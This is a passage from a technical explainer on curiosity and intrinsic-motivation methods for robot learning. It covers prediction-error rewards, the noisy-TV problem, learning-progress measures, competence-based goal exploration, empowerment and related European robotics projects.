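An encoder that is still learning adds a second kind of change. It may later encode the same percept differently, so the reward can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the robot has learned about the block. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues accept the first kind of change as part of curiosity and try to minimise the second, for example by using an encoder with random, frozen parameters. They also divide the rewards by a running estimate of how much their total varies, and they typically train on 128 copies of the environment at once, which makes learning much more stable. A laboratory with one physical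 arm can freeze the encoder and rescale the rewards, but it cannot train on many copies at once.

The reward can also run out while the robot is stuck in a place it already predicts well. Pathak's group trained a learner by curiosity alone on the first level of Super Mario Bros and then tested it on the third, where it averaged 319 on their measure of distance covered without further training. After more curiosity training on the third level, it averaged only 98. The learner could not get past a hard spot, and the model already predicted everything before that spot well. With almost no reward left, the policy slowly deteriorated. On the first level, a pit stopped the learner because crossing it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. A surprise reward could not help there, since the learner had never seen what lay beyond the pit and so had never been rewarded for reaching it.

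Sometimes the reward fades too slowly. A forward model learns only a little from each batch of experience, so it may still make large prediction errors when a robot returns to a room it saw a minute ago. In *Remember to be Curious*, Goli, Kerr and colleagues found that a learner trained with ICM in realistic 3D buildings fell into loops, returning to the same places and getting rewarded for the same errors. They replaced the forward model with a 3D reconstruction of the scene that incorporates each new view immediately, so a place stops earning reward as soon as the learner has seen it. This only works in static scenes, so it doesn't suit a robot that pushes objects around a table.

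Bhaskara and Wang point out that Schmidhuber's formula depends only on the latest action and its result, so it gives the robot no reason to keep its model from forgetting what it has learned. If training on tipping worsens the model's predictions about pushing, pushing becomes surprising again, and the arm can earn reward by relearning it.

### The noisy television

Suppose a screen beside the table flickers at random. At each moment its brightness is equally likely to be two units above or two units below its average. As with the block struck on its corner, the best single prediction is the average. That prediction is always off by 2, so the squared error stays at 4 no matter how much data the model gets. The arm can now either push the block or turn its camera to the screen.

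| Turn | Reward if the arm pushes the block each time | Expected reward if it watches the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 4 |

From the second push on, watching the screen gives more reward than pushing the block. The block's reward falls to a quarter of its previous value with every push, so even an endless series of pushes would give a total of only 9 / (1 − 1/4) = 12. Watching the screen gives that much in three turns, and the reward continues after that. A policy trained to maximise this reward will learn to watch the screen, although doing so does not improve the model.

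The result does not depend on how the engineer scales brightness against centimetres. Even if the screen's squared error were only 0.01, the screen would give more reward from the sixth push on. A reward that never fades eventually exceeds any reward that falls towards zero. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment about a television showing static.

Using a different measure of surprise does not solve the problem. The large-scale study defines its reward as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. A perfect model of a fair coin assigns each side a probability of one half, so with logarithms to base 2, every toss earns a reward of 1. Every roll of a die earns about 2.6. A robot that understood both perfectly would therefore still keep rolling dice, and would prefer them to coins.

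The harm noise does depends on whether the robot's actions can increase it. Suppose a faulty lamp flickers over the whole table, adding about 4 to the reward for every action. A first push then earns 13 and waiting earns 4, so the robot still gains 9 more by pushing the block. But real noise varies in strength from moment to moment, so the learner needs many more trials to detect that a third push is worth 0.56 more than waiting. The white noise in the test of ICM was of this kind, because it covered the same part of the image whatever the learner did.

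Now suppose the robot has a button that switches the flicker on. Hou and her colleagues call this action-triggered noise, as opposed to noise that is already there. The robot has the same choice if the screen is always on but visible only from one side of the table, because it can decide where to look. Pressing the button or turning the camera toward the screen has a higher expected reward than anything the model has already learned to predict.

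ICM offers much less protection here. The inverse model has to use what happened on the screen to infer that the robot pressed the button, so training now pushes the encoder to represent the screen. In the large-scale study, Burda's group tested a similar case by placing a television in a simulated nine-room maze and giving the learner an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learners received a curiosity reward and a point for reaching the last room. Without the television, they typically learned to reach it every time. The television slowed learning drastically, both with ICM's features and with those from a frozen random network. After long enough training, some learners did reach the last room consistently, but the point for reaching it gave them an incentive to leave the television. A robot rewarded only for surprise would not have that incentive.

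RND should avoid the trap in principle, because its target output is fixed for any given image, even a frame of static. In practice, each frame of static is a new image, and the predictor must train on a great many of them before its error falls. Hou and colleagues say that methods of this kind eventually escape noisy televisions, but only after wasting many samples. This is a bigger problem for a physical arm than for a simulated player.

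Many things in a workshop act like the television. A block dropped on its corner may fall either way, a crumpled cloth never folds the same way twice, and slack in the arm's gears adds small random errors to every movement. Burda's group notes that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information can have the same effect as true randomness. For example, a box with a loose weight inside obeys ordinary mechanics, but a robot that cannot see the weight may be unable to predict how the box will move.

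This trap led Schmidhuber to propose the improvement reward in his second 1991 paper. He also noted that rewarding raw error can send a learner to the hardest parts of its world before it has learned the easy ones.

### Why large movements earn more

A surprise reward also favours large, fast movements, even when nothing is random. After two pushes, the block model's coefficient is 0.725 and the true value is 0.8, so its prediction is wrong by 0.075 cm for every centimetre of push. A 10 cm push gives an error of 0.75 cm and a reward of 0.56, while a 20 cm push gives an error of 1.5 cm and a reward of 2.25. Doubling the movement quadruples the reward, although with an accurate camera either push would be enough to find the true coefficient.

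The larger push can earn this reward forever. At the learning rate used earlier, 20 cm pushes only make the prediction alternate between too short and too long, so each one earns another 2.25. The relationship is learnable, but the policy has settled on the one push length from which this model cannot learn it. This is the fourth cause of error on Burda's list, training that fails to find the best parameters, and here it persists because of the robot's choice of action.

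The same bias appears when a model predicts latent states, because a large movement usually changes the image, and therefore its encoding, more than a small one. Zarifis and colleagues describe this effect in a simulated arm and hand whose reward included the raw error of its world model. In the example they show, the arm made stronger and less smooth movements than one rewarded only for images that were hard to reconstruct. They reduced the effect by comparing each error with the error expected for that state and action. They show the change in behaviour only in individual runs and did not measure speed across many runs, but larger changes in the encoding do tend to produce larger errors, and so larger rewards. On a physical arm, fast movements also blur the camera image and shake the table, which makes the next percept harder to predict and raises the reward again.

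## Telling what can be learned from noise

A surprise reward treats all prediction error alike, although only part of it gives the robot anything to learn. Reducible (or epistemic) error is the part that more data would remove. Irreducible (or aleatoric) error comes from real randomness and stays, however much data the model gets. With squared errors, the two parts add up:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

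The screen beside the table flickers randomly, two units above or below its average brightness, so the variance is 4. A model that predicts the average has a mean squared error of 4, which is irreducible because training cannot lower it. If the model predicts one unit too high, the error is 5, and training can remove only 1. A 10 cm push always moves the block 8 cm, so training can remove all of the squared error of 9 from the first push.

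A robot can't tell from a single result how much of its prediction error is noise and how much learning could remove. Researchers have tried to estimate the part that learning could remove from how the error falls with practice, how far the robot's beliefs change, how much several models disagree, and how much error a second network predicts.

### Rewarding improvement

Bhaskara and Wang write a one-step version of the improvement reward from Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper as

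r = e(s, a | θ) − e(s, a | θ′)

Here e is the prediction error for action a in state s, θ is the model before it trains on the result, and θ′ is the model afterwards. Schmidhuber built the original system from four networks and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. He found that, in an artificial world with random events, it could outperform earlier systems that gathered training data by methods such as random search.

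With squared errors, the block and the screen now compare as follows.

| Turn | Block: squared error | Block: progress | Screen: squared error | Screen: average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 4 | 0 |

The arm now has no incentive to watch the screen. The rewards for pushing the block can total at most 9, the starting error, because each push earns the resulting drop in error. The 20 cm pushes that kept earning 2.25 under a surprise reward now earn nothing, because they never improve the model.

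However, the reward of zero for the screen assumes that the robot measures progress on fresh frames, whereas the formula compares the old and new models on the result that the new model has just trained on. Suppose the model predicts the average brightness, the next frame is two units brighter, and training halves the error, as it does for the block. The squared error on that frame falls from 4 to 1, so the arm earns a reward of 3. But the model has become worse, because its new prediction is one unit too high, which raises the average squared error on future frames from 4 to 5.

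Oudeyer and colleagues raise a related objection, which Schmidhuber himself pointed out: the formula works only if the model learns slowly. Suppose a program memorises each frame and predicts that the next one will be the same. Half the time the brightness changes by four units, and memorising the new frame cuts the squared error on it from 16 to 0. The program therefore receives an average reward of 8 per frame without getting any better at predicting the screen.

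### Comparing similar situations

Averaging errors over many experiences makes progress less sensitive to chance, but the experiences have to be comparable. Some early systems compared the latest errors with slightly older ones, regardless of what the robot had been doing. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) explain how this fails in front of a television showing static. The robot's error drops when it closes its eyes, because darkness is easy to predict, so it can earn reward indefinitely by opening and closing them. The arm could do the same by alternating between the screen, where its squared error is 4, and a familiar push, where it is 0.14.

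Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) compares prediction errors only within the same kind of situation. When the robot closes its eyes, its error is no lower than the last time it closed them, so it gets no reward.

The program groups similar situations by splitting the sensorimotor space (all combinations of sensor readings and action settings) into regions. It starts with one region and stores every experience there. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences (50 in the 2004 version), the program cuts it in two at some value of one sensor reading or action setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own list of past prediction errors and its own predictor, which finds the most similar stored experience and copies its outcome.

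The learning progress in a region is

LP = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

where Ē(t) is the average of the region's latest squared errors and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ experiences earlier. In the 2007 version, τ is typically 15 and the averages are smoothed over about 25 errors. To choose an action, the program generates some candidates, looks up the region each one falls in, and picks the one whose region has shown the most progress. On some steps (20 per cent in 2004), it picks an action at random.

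Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC on a simulated wheeled robot that could make sounds. Depending on the pitch, a toy in the room jumped to the robot, stood still or moved at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. This was easy when the toy jumped and impossible when it moved at random. When the toy stood still, the robot had to learn how its wheel speeds changed the distance.

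For about the first 250 actions, the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on sounds that made the toy jump, and later on sounds that made it stand still. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first, because it spent a third of its time with the stationary toy while the curious robot was still learning the easier case of the jumping toy.

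### A robot dog on a play mat

For a physical test, Oudeyer's group put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The dog could not walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the angle of the head, one for the depth of the crouch, and two for the strength and angle of the swing. Its percept was three yes-or-no readings of whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next action. A run took nearly a day.

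The experimenters tracked how often the dog looked around, bit or swung its leg, where it was looking, and how often it succeeded in biting or hitting one of two toys. Nobody had programmed it to bite or hit either one. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the dog began with random movements and then spent a while turning its head. Next it bit in all directions, and then it swung its leg in all directions. It then spent some time looking around one of the toys before it started biting the toy it could bite. Finally, it learned to hit the other toy. In an earlier run that the 2004 paper describes, the dog at times matched the right movement to the right toy 30 times as often as it would have at random.

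Because runs took so long, the team recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. In every run, the simulated dog went through a period of regularly biting the right toy, and in 78 per cent it went through a period of regularly hitting the right one. In 34 per cent of runs, it followed the full sequence of first only looking around, then biting and hitting with poor aim, and then biting and hitting with good aim.

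The design probably influenced this order. Looking around uses two of the five numbers, biting uses three and hitting uses four, so the movements ranged from simple to complex, and a robot that follows learning progress would tend to learn them in that order. The play mat also had little noise, apart from people walking past, who could trigger the swing sensor. The simulation with the randomly moving toy is therefore better evidence that IAC avoids noise, and the experiment with the robot dog is better evidence that IAC can order its own learning.

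### Measuring changes in belief

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the robot's beliefs. The robot assigns a probability p(θ) to every possible setting θ of its model's parameters, and after observing data D, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the new beliefs and the old:

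IG = Σ p(θ | D) log [p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

Suppose the arm assigns equal probabilities to the block being light or heavy, and a push gives a result that is nine times as likely if the block is light. The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. A second result of the same kind raises the probability of a light block to nearly 0.99, but adds only about 0.10 bits. A frame of static is equally likely whether the block is light or heavy, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged and the gain is zero, even the first time.

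This method needs a lot of computation and memory. A network can have millions of parameters, and no computer can store a probability for every combination of their values. VIME, an early system from Houthooft and colleagues (2016), approximates these probabilities with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a spread for each parameter instead of a single value. The program updates the means and spreads after new experience, and the reward is the divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Hou and colleagues say that methods of this kind still need a lot of computation and are hard to scale up to camera images.

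Oudeyer also objects that exact Bayesian learning requires the learner to know every possible hypothesis from the start. The baby who wants the sweets can't assign a probability to fetching a chair and climbing it, because it has not yet thought of using a chair that way. He regards learning progress as a rule of thumb that needs less computation and works without a complete list of hypotheses.

### Asking several models

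A simpler way to estimate what the robot doesn't know is to train several forward models, starting from different random parameters. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = Varᵢ [fᵢ(s, a)]

For example, three models of the block might start with coefficients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They predict that a 10 cm push will move the block 5, 7 and 9 cm, which gives a variance of about 2.7. With enough practice, they all predict about 8 cm and the reward disappears. For the screen, they all learn to predict the average brightness, so they agree even though their predictions are wrong for every frame.

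The formula doesn't include the outcome, so the robot can calculate this reward before it acts. In Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020), a world model imagines sequences of latent states, and an ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state at each step. The policy trains on these imagined sequences to reach states where the networks disagree. A robot could use this to head for something unfamiliar several steps away, whereas a surprise reward comes only after the robot gets there. Sekar's group tested the method only on simulated bodies.

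Bhaskara and Wang say that training and running several models takes substantially more computation than curiosity with a single model. The ensemble also takes time to distinguish noise, because models trained on only a few frames may still give different predictions of the screen's average brightness. It can also treat something learnable as noise. If none of the models can represent the edge of the table, they may all make the same wrong prediction about it, and the robot will have no reason to explore there.

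### A network that predicts the error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two networks. One is an ordinary forward model. Its error, ε, is the logarithm of its mean squared error. The other, the error model g, trains on a short queue of recent errors and learns what error the previous version of the forward model would make, on average, for a given percept o and action a. The reward is

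r = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the present forward model's error on the percept that follows. The forward model hasn't trained on that percept yet, so the robot can't earn a reward just because its model has fitted the latest frame of static. On the screen, the old and new models do equally well, and the average reward is zero.

With logarithms, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. Each 10 cm push divides the block's squared error by four, so in principle each one earns log 4, or about 1.39, until camera noise stops the error from falling further. Doubling both errors doesn't change the reward, which removes the direct bias towards large movements. The drawback is that refining an already accurate prediction can earn as much as correcting a bad one.

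Hou's group also prove a theorem that relates this reward to information gain. They assume that observations have independent, normally distributed noise, and that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

They also assume that the trained model explains the data at least as well as models drawn from the updated beliefs do on average. The model that fits the data best always meets this condition. It then follows that

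r ≥ IG / c

and the reward is zero if the information gain is zero. The converse also holds, provided that models with different squared errors give the data different probabilities.

The theorem guarantees that a small reward means a small information gain, but a large reward could come with either a large or a small gain. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as Hou's group call it. It also averages over all the models the robot considered possible before it saw the data, whereas the program averages the errors of a single earlier model, so the proof doesn't fully cover the program.

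In the experiments, simulated learners explored a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, using only intrinsic reward. The maze had a normal version and two noisy ones. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels. In the other, a random photograph replaced the camera image when the learner chose to stay idle. LPM reached an average of 1,348 positions across the three versions, with ten runs of each, 7.6 per cent more than the next best method. It did best in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 positions with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the normal maze, it came slightly behind EDT, which rewards distance from remembered states and reached 1,276 positions.

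LPM also had the highest score in four of six comparisons on Atari games, where the learners received the game's score as well as a curiosity reward. Adding the random photographs lowered LPM's score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with the photographs. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

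A simpler test measured the share of possible positions and speeds that each method explored with a simulated car in a valley. Without noise, an ensemble covered 91 per cent and LPM covered 77 per cent. When the learner could also choose an action that replaced its sensor readings with random numbers, the ensemble's coverage fell to 61 per cent and LPM's to 67 per cent. LPM's lead with noise is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

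### Subtracting the error that will remain

LPM compares the present model with an earlier one, whereas Curiosity-Critic compares it with the model the robot will have at the end of training. Bhaskara and Wang start from an ideal reward, which measures how much a training step improves the model in total on everything the robot has experienced so far. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on that whole history at every step.

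To avoid this, they add up the ideal rewards over the whole of training, without giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the errors on one particular push go from 9 to 5 to 2 as the model trains. The improvements are 9 − 5 and 5 − 2, so the fives cancel and the total is 9 − 2. However many training steps there are, only the first and last errors remain. The reward for a single action can therefore be

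r = e(s, a | θ) − e(s, a | θ_final)

The robot doesn't have the final model yet, so Bhaskara and Wang replace that model's error with the average error a fully trained model would make. This average is the irreducible error if the model is good enough. A small network learns to predict this baseline for each state and action. Its training target is the forward model's error just after each update. They call this network a critic, but it doesn't estimate future reward as a critic in reinforcement learning does. They expect it to learn faster than the forward model because it only has to estimate how hard an outcome is to predict.

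Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases of this formula. It gives the surprise reward when the baseline is zero, and the improvement reward when the baseline is the error after one update. With squared errors and the correct baselines, the robot gets the same reward for pushing the block as it does under the surprise reward, but on average it gets no reward from the screen.

However, replacing the final model weakens the argument for the method. The ideal reward penalises forgetting, because the final model makes large errors on pushes if it has forgotten how to predict them. The substitute baseline assumes a fully trained model, which removes that penalty, so a robot could again earn reward by relearning what its model had forgotten, as it could with Schmidhuber's formulas.

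Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The learner started on the noisy side of the boundary and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. They then measured the forward model's average error on the learnable left half, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

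| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true baseline | 1.74 |

By step 15,000, the learner rewarded for surprise was spending essentially all its time in the noisy half, and its model ended up no better than an untrained one. Curiosity-Critic spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random moves.

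The one-step improvement reward did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, including a noisy one, which is the same problem as with the frame of static. They add that random movement works unusually well on this grid because there are no walls and the learner starts next to the learnable half. They expect it to do much worse in a maze. Their comparison doesn't include LPM or an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether Curiosity-Critic is better than either.

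### When learnable things look like noise

Progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy averages. Suppose the squared errors in some activity vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 4. If the robot compares two separate averages of 25 trials each, the difference will typically be off by about 1.1, more than the 0.42 the robot earns for the third push. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take 3,200 trials for each average. By then, the robot would probably have learned whatever there was to learn, and its estimate would be out of date.

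A model can also fail to improve on something that a better model could learn. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that with a limited network, their baseline includes any error that network cannot remove. They consider this an advantage, because the robot spends its time on things its model can learn. But a robot with a small model would also give up on the box with a loose weight inside, just as it gives up on static. If engineers later gave it a larger model, the old baseline would still mark the box as not worth exploring until the robot happened to try it again.

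Some skills also take a lot of practice before the error begins to fall. In the simulation with the wheeled robot and the toy, the error for the harder sounds rose at first, while the robot was mostly practicing the easy ones. Without the examples that its occasional random actions kept adding, IAC would not have detected that the harder sounds were learnable. A robot that chose actions solely by recent progress could have abandoned them.

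Most tests of these methods have used simple or simulated worlds, and the robot dog had only three yes-or-no sensors. The methods may also need more experience than a physical robot can collect. At the dog's pace of one action per second, the 35,000 steps on the grid would take nearly ten hours, and the 20 million steps that LPM needed in Montezuma's Revenge would take more than seven months.

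## Robots that set their own goals

A robot using Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity chooses an action and then learns to predict the result. A robot can instead start by setting itself a goal, such as moving the block 20 cm to the right, and then look for an action that achieves it. It looks for goals it is getting better at reaching, rather than predictions it can improve. Researchers call this improvement competence progress.

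A robot can be good at predicting the effects of its actions but bad at achieving goals, or the reverse. It may correctly predict that a block will fall when pushed over the table's edge, yet be unable to pick it up again. It may also know one reliable way to push the block into a corner without being able to predict what most other pushes would do. Competence progress therefore suits Barto's view that curiosity exists to build skills, which require only limited models.

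### From a goal to a measure of interest

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, set out the whole procedure and tested it on machines including a simulated arm with 15 joints. An engineer first defines a goal space, a short list of numbers that describes the results the robot can aim for. For the arm, the numbers were the two coordinates of its tip. For a four-legged robot, they were its position and orientation after walking for a fixed time.

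The program picks a point in the goal space and tries to move the tip there. It uses stored experience to estimate how small changes in the joint angles would move the tip, then makes the change that should bring the tip closer to the goal. If the tip's movement is very different from the estimate, the arm makes 20 small random movements around its current position to improve the estimate, and the program then continues. The program ends the attempt after a set number of movements.

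The program then scores the attempt:

competence = −(distance from the goal at the end) / (distance from the goal at the start)

A tip that starts 20 cm from the goal and finishes 5 cm away scores −0.25. The best score is 0, and any attempt that leaves the tip further away than it started scores −1. Failed attempts are also useful, because the program treats the tip's final position as a goal it has reached. Similarly, an arm that tries to push the block to the 20 cm mark but only gets it to 12 cm has learned how to move a block 12 cm.

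Like Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the program splits its space into regions, but these are regions of goals instead of actions. For each region, it takes the most recent attempts, adds up the competence scores in the older half and in the newer half, and calculates

interest = |older sum − newer sum| / number of attempts

Suppose the arm has made ten recent attempts in each of four regions.

| Region | Average of older five | Average of newer five | Interest |
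|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the arm | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Middle of the table | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Far edge of the table | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Out of reach | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The program subtracts the lowest interest value from each region's value, then chooses regions in proportion to what remains. It would pick the middle of the table 80 per cent of the time and the far edge 20 per cent of the time. It ignores the nearest region because the arm has mastered it, and the last one because practice there doesn't help. Baranes and Oudeyer typically chose 70 per cent of goals this way. Another 20 per cent were random points in the goal space, and the remaining 10 per cent were close to an earlier goal where the robot had done badly.

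The formula ignores the sign of the change in competence, so the robot also favours goals at which it is getting worse. If a joint breaks, the robot returns to goals it used to reach and can relearn them. But the same rule led the simulated arm, after practising near its rest position, to spend a period aiming almost entirely at places it could not reach. The arm was 50 units long and goals could lie anywhere in an area of 150 by 300 units, so it could reach only about 9 per cent of them. The first regions were large, and some contained a small strip that the arm had already mastered. Average competence in these regions started high and fell as failures accumulated, and the formula scored this fall as interesting. Further splits separated the reachable places from the rest, and Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that the robot discovered its own limits.

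### Why goals scale better than actions

Describing one movement of the simulated arm takes 30 numbers: 15 joint angles and 15 changes to them. If a program divided the range of each number in half, it would have more than a billion combinations to compare, and it would need several trials of each to measure progress. The goal space has only two coordinates, so halving the range of each gives four regions. Baranes and Oudeyer say that their earlier method, which used progress in prediction to choose which actions to explore, was efficient only up to about nine or ten control dimensions.

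The arm can also put its tip in the same place in many ways. A robot that explores actions can spend a long time on variations that all have the same effect, such as learning ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. A goal needs only one solution, so the robot can move on once it has found one. In the experiments, choosing goals by competence progress was more efficient than choosing them at random or using several standard ways of exploring actions.

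The drawback is that the robot learns only part of the forward model. If a cup blocks the one push it knows, it may have no alternative ready.

The argument also depends on a goal space with few dimensions, which somebody has to choose. If an engineer describes the block only by its position, the robot will never set out to turn it over. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) tries to remove the need for an engineer's choice by having the robot learn how to represent goals from observations of another agent. Engineers can also supply several goal spaces and let the robot choose among them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), a physical humanoid robot learned this way that it could use some objects as tools to move others. It discovered the more complex skills only when nobody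 had fixed the order of learning in advance.

### Counting options instead of choosing goals

Empowerment measures how much influence a robot's actions have over what it will later perceive, without singling out any particular result as a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because owning one gives them more options. The formula is

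E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all choices of p(a)

Here s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the percept that follows. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the percept gives about the action. This depends on how often the robot takes each action, so the formula uses the probabilities p(a) that give the highest value. The robot does not have to carry out any of these actions, because empowerment depends only on what it could do.

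Suppose the arm has two actions, pushing the block left or pushing it right. If the block slides freely, the next image always shows which action the arm took, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the block is wedged and both actions lead to the same image, its empowerment is 0. If a faulty motor reverses the command one time in ten, the image shows the command less reliably and empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the robot can tell apart, so eight distinguishable results give 3 bits.

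An example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the formula takes the maximum. A robot has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. If it chose among them with equal probability, the result would carry only about 0.08 bits of information. If it chose the unusual action half the time, the result would carry 1 bit, the correct value for a robot that can bring about either state.

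Empowerment works well even with the noisy television. A screen that flickers regardless of what the robot does adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. A button that turns the flicker on adds 1 bit, as a button for an ordinary lamp would, because the robot controls only whether the screen is on.

However, a robot that maximises empowerment may have little reason to explore. Suppose it can move one square in any of four directions on an open grid, or stay where it is. In the middle, it can reach 61 squares within five steps, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. In a corner, it can reach only 21, and its empowerment is 4.4 bits. The robot would therefore go to the middle and stay there, even if it knew little about the rest of the grid. Salge and colleagues accept this and describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity. They also warn that the robot won't seek a state that people want if that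 state leaves it with few options. For example, a robot asked to put its blocks in a box and close the lid would lose empowerment by doing so.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. Five actions already give 3,125 possible five-step sequences, and noise or continuous movement makes the problem harder. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that researchers often have to use approximations. In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of only one basic demonstration on a physical robot, a Sony AIBO.

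### Three European projects

Baldassarre's institute in Rome, ISTC-CNR, took part in three European projects on robots that learn without set tasks. The institute gives the dates as 31 December 2008 to 29 April 2013 for IM-CLeVeR, 1 November 2016 to 30 April 2021 for GOAL-Robots, and 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2026 for PILLAR-Robots.

IM-CLeVeR (Intrinsically Motivated Cumulative Learning Versatile Robots) studied how intrinsic motivation helps animals and robots learn on their own, beginning with observations of how curious children explore. GOAL-Robots added goals. In Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), Baldassarre and his colleague Vieri Giuliano Santucci define a goal as an internal representation that the robot can activate when the state or event it represents is absent, and that directs the robot's attention, behaviour and learning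 once active.

GOAL-Robots brought together four groups. A laboratory in Paris studied how children learn goals and skills, one in Frankfurt worked on vision and movement, one in Darmstadt led the work on physical robots, and Baldassarre's group coordinated the project. They planned a demonstration every year, on robots such as the iCub humanoid or Kuka arms. In the last, a robot would look at objects arranged in containers and on shelves. A person would then mix them up, and the robot would have to restore the original arrangement using skills it had acquired while pursuing its own goals.

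This kind of test exposes a weakness of self-set goals. A robot with limited time to explore may practise a little of everything, including many things its owner will never ask for. PILLAR-Robots tried to correct this by having the robot use a purpose, meaning what its users or designers want, to direct the goals it sets itself. For example, a user might want help with toys without saying in advance whether the robot will have to collect them, sort them or put them on a shelf. The robot would then choose for itself what to practise with the toys.

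In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call a robot's internal representation of a purpose a "desire" and name three problems that designers have to solve. The desire has to match what the person wants, which also matters for safety. The robot has to connect the desire to specific goals, such as putting a particular car in a particular box. When it has several desires, it has to decide which one to follow.

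### A test with blue and green cubes

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, built a robot program that takes a spoken purpose, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects". Speech recognition turns the sentence into text, and a vision network lists the objects on the table. A language model then picks out the relevant ones. The arm starts each exploration near one of these objects, and its reward has three parts with equal weight:

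r = disagreement + near + lifted

The first part is the disagreement among several predictors, as in Plan2Explore. "Near" is 1 if the gripper is within 15 cm of a relevant object and 0 otherwise. "Lifted" is 1 if the object is at least 5 cm above its starting height. Another policy learns to reach goals given as images from the robot's own stored experience.

The experiment used a simulated Kuka arm with five movable joints, surrounded by three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes. After training, Cartoni and colleagues tested the arm on 24 goals: six arm postures, two reaching goals, eight pushing goals and eight in which it had to put a cube in the correct box. They compared their program with LEXA, which it builds on, and with their own version of ALAN, which rewards changes in the surroundings and starts the gripper near objects.

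With the purpose, the arm did better than both on goals involving the chosen cube. It learned to pick up the cube and put it in a box, which the other programs never began to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cube, and about as well as LEXA on postures. The evidence is thin, with three training runs per condition and nine for LEXA. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the purpose, because only the new program was rewarded for lifting. Testing a version rewarded for lifting any cube would show how much of the gain came from singling out one cube in the reward.

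### What PILLAR-Robots delivered

The project's larger aim was to test such robots outside simulation. According to PAL Robotics' *PILLAR-Robots*, the Barcelona company was to use its TIAGo and TIAGo++ robots in food processing, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. The target was level 5 on the European Union's nine-level technology readiness scale, at which a technology works in conditions resembling its intended use.

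*Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, covers October 2023 to March 2025. By the end of that period, the partners were developing realistic scenarios, installing the main software modules in physical robots and starting real-world tests. The report lists demonstrators in all three fields among its results, and a 20 per cent gain in savings or productivity among its long-term impacts. It gives no measured success rate for any field, so these are better read as targets than as findings.

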